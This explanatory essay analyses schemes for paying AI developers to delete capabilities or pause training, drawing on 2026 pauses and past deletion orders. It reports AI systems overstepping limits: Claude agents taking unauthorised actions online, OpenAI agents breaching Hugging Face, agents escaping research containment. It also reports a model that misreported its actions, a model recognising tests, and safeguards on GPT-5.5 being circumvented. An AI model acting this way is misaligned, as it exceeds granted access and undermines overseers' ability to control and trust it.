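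Future work is harder to measure because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Suppose a developer used 100 units of computing last year and plans to use 400 this year. If the government takes last year as the baseline, the developer must give up 300 planned units before it earns anything, and will probably refuse. If the government instead pays for reductions from the developer's own forecast, the developer has a reason to inflate that forecast to 600.

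Outsiders can rarely check such a forecast. When Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. A sponsor that paid for delays would have to rely on the seller's own account of its original schedule.

### Building a capability to sell it

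Nobody would train a frontier model just to collect a payment for deleting it, because training costs so much and the finished model can earn more from customers. It would be cheaper to take an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and train it further on a dangerous subject. If this cost 100,000 and the sponsor paid 1 million to have the model deleted, it would be profitable on average whenever the chance of payment was above 10 per cent.

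The uranium purchase avoided this problem by paying less than it cost to make new weapons-grade uranium. A sponsor would struggle to do the same with AI because the cost of building a given capability keeps falling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that each year, training a model to the same level takes about a sixth of the computing it took the year before. If a capability costs 60 million to build and the sponsor offers 20 million for it, nobody would build it for the payment this year. Next year it might cost 10 million, and the same offer would bring a profit. The sponsor would have to cut its offer to a sixth every year, or pay only for models that were already on its list.

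Someone who sells a gun no longer has it, whereas someone who sells a model's weights can keep a copy and sell it again.

### Copying and rebuilding

Inspectors could verify how a developer uses its chips, since a large cluster is hard to hide. But watching every chip wouldn't reveal whether an employee has a copy of the model's weights on a drive at home. If a developer deleted its official copy, inspectors couldn't tell whether it had given up the capability, as when uranium is diluted, or could still recover it, as when fuel rods are left in sealed containers.

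Even a true deletion loses its value over time. If a capability takes C in computing costs to build today, then after t years at Epoch's rate it takes

C / 6ᵗ

A model that costs 100 million to train would cost about 17 million to reproduce after one year and about 3 million after two. Developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, which may not get cheaper as quickly, so the total cost should fall more slowly. The same trend weakens any fixed limit on computing. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but with two more years of algorithmic progress, a run at that limit could match one that takes 36 times as many operations today.

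The lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones suggests how soon others catch up. Epoch AI estimates that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The equivalent estimate in October 2025 was about three months, so the overall gap has not been closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag, six to seven months, for hacking and other cyber skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

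These figures could make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, since developers can prepare for well-known tests. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but that it was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. A weaker model can still be dangerous, however. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

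Using a capability also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of performance on frontier tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year in its 2025 data, so a task that costs $100 to run now might cost $10 to $20 next year. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card have matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier.

A payment to one developer therefore buys an expensive delay. Anthropic has recently been spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If a sponsor covered only that bill for a year of inactivity, and an open-weight model reached the same level after four to seven months, the capability would be available elsewhere for the remaining five to eight months the sponsor had paid for.

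That may be too pessimistic, because open-weight developers partly follow the closed ones. They can train on a closed model's answers and imitate methods that have visibly worked. If a company gave up a capability before showing it to anyone, others would have nothing to copy and might take longer to develop it. Timing matters even more for open-weight models, because a sponsor would have to pay before the release. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove these models' guardrails, and once the weights are public, the developer has nothing left to surrender.

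### Who the rules would reach

Afghan eradication teams often went to fields near a road. The AI equivalent of such a field is a company that publishes safety reports and submits its models for testing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but does not yet cover open-weight ones. This kind of selective enforcement can happen without bribes, because an American company with known offices is easier to reach than thousands of people who have downloaded a file.

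If the rules slow only closed models, some users will move to open ones, and the harm will move with them. But extending the rules to open models could also hinder defenders who use them. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the site used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. However, attackers can change tactics in a week, much faster than a hospital can improve its defences.

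The small number of frontier developers is still an advantage, because a government can station inspectors in a handful of companies but not on 215,000 coca farms. The inspectors would have access to the newest and most capable models, but older capabilities would spread beyond the government's control.

### When a bad test result is expensive

A farmer usually knows he is growing coca, but a developer may not know what its model can do until someone tests it. If a bad result brings a penalty or a compulsory pause, the developer has a reason to avoid testing.

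Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a test would reveal a dangerous capability. The law would then force a pause that costs the developer 100, although pausing would also spare it accidents that would have cost it 60 on average. Testing changes its expected earnings by

0.3 × (60 − 100) = −12

so it would rather not test. An expected fine above 12 for releasing an untested model would change its decision. It could still choose an easy test, unless an outside auditor ran it.

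The chemical industry offers some evidence that companies withhold bad results. In 1991 the United States Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced and capped penalties to companies that handed over studies of health risks they should already have reported. In response, companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports that they had withheld.

There is no comparable evidence that penalties have led AI developers to test less, and the EU's power to fine them is only a few months old. The nearest evidence concerns the limits on outside testing. AISI found a way around all the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. A tight launch schedule would explain the lack of proper testing just as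 well as fear of another bad result would.

OpenAI's handling of its next major model, Astra, is evidence to the contrary. On 7 August 2026 it announced that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, a finding that triggered its own strictest controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to research, and says many Astra tasks stayed on hold until engineers had secured the systems they ran on. So a developer did report a finding that set back its own research. But OpenAI had written the rules itself and could change them if they became too burdensome. It had also just had a serious breach, so staying silent would have been risky too.

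Another weakness of acting only on failed tests is that a pass proves little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, revised September) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability" across settings, and mentions evidence that the model sometimes recognises when it is being tested. A regulator could reduce developers' incentive to avoid bad news by fining them for skipping or hiding tests, and by responding to honestly reported bad results with extra safeguards rather than fines. Some of the incentive would remain, because the safeguards would still cost developers money.

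### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work several times in 2026, though no sponsor paid them to. These pauses are the closest evidence of how developers behave when they restrain themselves. Most affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Anthropic's last delay affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

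| Announced in 2026 | Company | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible cyber abilities |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Temporarily | Unauthorised actions by Claude, its AI model |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
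| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | The model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Both companies had strong reasons of their own to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August announcement to the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted some training after its agents also took unauthorised action on the internet from testing environments. A company whose software breaks into other people's systems risks lawsuits and lost customers, whatever it thinks about wider dangers.

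This makes additionality a serious problem for any scheme that pays developers to pause. If a sponsor had offered OpenAI $100 million for each day without training, the sponsor would have paid $2.5 billion for the August and September pauses. OpenAI stopped for those 25 days without the offer, so the payment would not have added any days. Paying for future pauses could be even worse value, because a company that expects payment has a reason to wait for it before fixing a problem.

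The pauses were also short and were meant to let the companies carry on. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these, cut off internet access, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* sets out the new containment measures, which improve safety if they work. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the repairs.

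OpenAI went furthest with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released. It said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done. These are safety problems, but they would also annoy paying customers, so OpenAI might have held the model back on commercial grounds alone. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the replacement as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. The public had to wait for a new version, but OpenAI gave up no capability that it wanted to sell.

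Anthropic's November delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model is a better candidate for restraint beyond self-interest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety work. Anthropic also said it had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and other outlets reported the decision the day Amodei announced it.

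Tech Trenches is more sceptical. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares to the public, and it kept selling its existing products as usual. But a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something. Securities law thus gave outsiders a little verification that the company's essay could not. They still cannot tell how capable the next model would have been without the six-week delay, or what the company did with the chips in the meantime.

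### Waiting for rivals

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition makes sense for a single company that fears losing its customers to a less careful rival, but it works badly if everyone adopts it. Two companies can both stop if each promises to stop when the other does, but not if each promises to stop only when it is well ahead, because at most one of them can be ahead. Companies would rarely meet the condition anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more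 than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Anthropic nevertheless paused twice in the months after it weakened the pledge. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. A written pledge is therefore a poor guide to what a developer will do, which may be more or less than it promised. The pauses were also short enough that Anthropic didn't need any rival's cooperation. Six weeks is about a third of the four-month lead that closed models have over open ones.

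A company will do less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, so that AI does not speed up its own development too quickly. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The 14-day rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

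In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that would impose speed limits on all frontier developers, but calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, responds that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He therefore concludes that a slowdown probably needs an international agreement, and would pause research as soon as possible to help negotiate one.

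Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months. A domestic slowdown might fit within that lead if a year is enough, but if the work takes ten years, Lifland's conclusion follows from Amodei's own figure.

A leader that slows down may also slow the companies that imitate it. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading to set an example pushes others to race too. If they are right, a pause by the leader would slow the field more than its market share suggests, because rivals would lose both the pressure to keep up and the example they were copying. Nobody has measured this effect, and rivals could equally treat the pause as a chance to overtake.

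### Orders to delete models

Governments have made companies destroy AI models because of where the data came from, not because of what the models could do. In 2021 the United States Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case alleging that the photo-storage company Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures, and to confirm the deletions in a sworn statement.

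In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial images and the models derived from them, and also to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

Deleting a model is a powerful penalty because it takes away what the company gained from the offence, but the company can train a new one on other data. By the time of the settlement, Everalbum had become a facial-recognition business called Paravision, which said that its latest model used none of the app's photos. The order punished the misuse of personal data, as the FTC intended, but the company kept its facial-recognition capability.

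Sworn statements are also weak evidence of deletion. Facebook received written assurances that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had destroyed data taken from Facebook users. In March 2018, Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed. The following year, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, but the company was already bankrupt.

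An order against a frontier developer would put more money at stake. If a small fraction of the training data is unlawful, engineers can't reliably remove its influence from the finished model, so a regulator might have to choose between accepting the model and destroying work worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Like Becker's juries, officials may hesitate to impose so severe a penalty, and a developer that expects this has less reason to check its data.

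### Keeping hazardous data out of reach

Restricting data before training avoids the problem of removing it afterwards. In February 2026, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five levels of risk, much as laboratories have levels of physical security. Most data would stay open, and the tightest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that could help an AI model predict or design the most dangerous properties of pathogens.

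This proposal has a natural baseline because it concentrates on data that scientists have not yet produced. Governments fund much of the research, so they could attach conditions to their grants without paying anyone extra. But tiers can't take back data that is already public, and they could delay work during an epidemic, when researchers in many countries need the same information within days.

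The number of people with copies matters as much as the rules. If 500 laboratories each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the data in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. With 20 laboratories, it is about 10 per cent. Letting researchers analyse the data on a secure computer, without downloading it, would mean fewer copies while allowing more of the research to continue.

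AI developers can also filter hazardous material out of their training data. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without documents on dangerous biology. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well on unrelated tasks. They also withstood a good deal of further training meant to restore the knowledge, far better than models that had learned it and then been taught to refuse. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can strip out their refusals.

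Filtering has two limits. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was included with the question, for example from a search engine. Filters also miss some harmful material. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering lowered a test model's score on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed only about a third of what the model knew beyond guessing.

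Others can also add excluded data back to a model if the data stays public. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, a model it released openly in 2025. Other researchers later recovered part of the missing ability by training the model further on such genomes. Filtering and restricted access therefore depend on each other, since a filter does little if anyone can download what it removed.

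### Paying for deletion

Victims of data theft have often paid criminals to delete stolen files, and these cases show that a promise of deletion is unreliable. In December 2024 a hacker stole records of students and teachers from PowerSchool, an American school software company. PowerSchool paid a ransom and received a video that appeared to show the data being deleted. In May 2025 school districts in the United States and Canada received new demands from someone who had the same data.

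UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, paid hackers $22 million in 2024 after they attacked its subsidiary Change Healthcare. An associate of the hackers complained that they had kept his share and said he still had the data. A second group then demanded another payment. When British police and their partners seized the servers of the extortion group LockBit that year, they found data from victims who had paid. Coveware, a company that negotiates with extortionists, reported in 2020 that one group showed victims fake files as proof of deletion.

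Victims who pay for a key to unlock their files can test whether it works, but nobody can test whether the criminal still has a copy of the data. He will honour a promise to delete it only if his reputation with future victims is worth more to him than selling the data again, and he can escape a bad reputation by changing his group's name. We cannot tell from these cases how often criminals break the promise, because a copy that is kept but never used leaves no more trace than one that was deleted. The cases do show that a payment and a convincing demonstration of deletion do not guarantee that the data is gone.

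An AI developer is easier to hold to a promise than an anonymous hacker. It has offices, auditors, employees who might report it, and assets that a court can seize. A sponsor could pay in instalments that stop if the model or data appears elsewhere. Brokers who buy unpatched software flaws often use such terms to discourage sellers from selling the same flaw twice. Instalments make the seller careful with the copies he knows about, but they can't protect against a copy stolen earlier or reveal one that its owner uses in secret.

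### Whether a list advertises what is on it

A public offer to buy dangerous data would reveal which data the sponsor thinks is dangerous and roughly how much it is worth. There is some evidence that warnings can spread interest in this way. In a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple such weapons were to make. One memo can't show how often this happens, and al-Qaeda never managed to use a biological weapon, but the memo is a direct statement from the kind of reader a sponsor should worry about.

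Withdrawing material can also draw attention to it. The New York Times reported in early 2002 that the American government was quietly removing more than 6,600 technical documents, mostly on biological and chemical weapons, from public release. The government could stop supplying new copies but could not retrieve the old ones, and anyone who had them now knew they were sensitive.

Besides the risk of advertising, buying data creates an incentive to enter the market. If a sponsor paid scientists for each hazardous dataset they agreed not to publish, some would have a reason to produce more. Sellers would also keep their knowledge even if they deleted every file. A sponsor that wants to reduce the hazard from such data would do better to fund safer research or secure storage, because neither rewards people for making the data more dangerous.

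Governments can also control items without naming each one in public. They can restrict broad classes of data, so the rule does not single out the worst examples. SecureDNA, a system that screens synthetic DNA orders, uses encryption to compare each order with a database of hazards without revealing the order or the database. AI developers could use a similar method to check training data against a confidential list. Someone would still have to compile and guard the list, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether officials had put harmless research on it.
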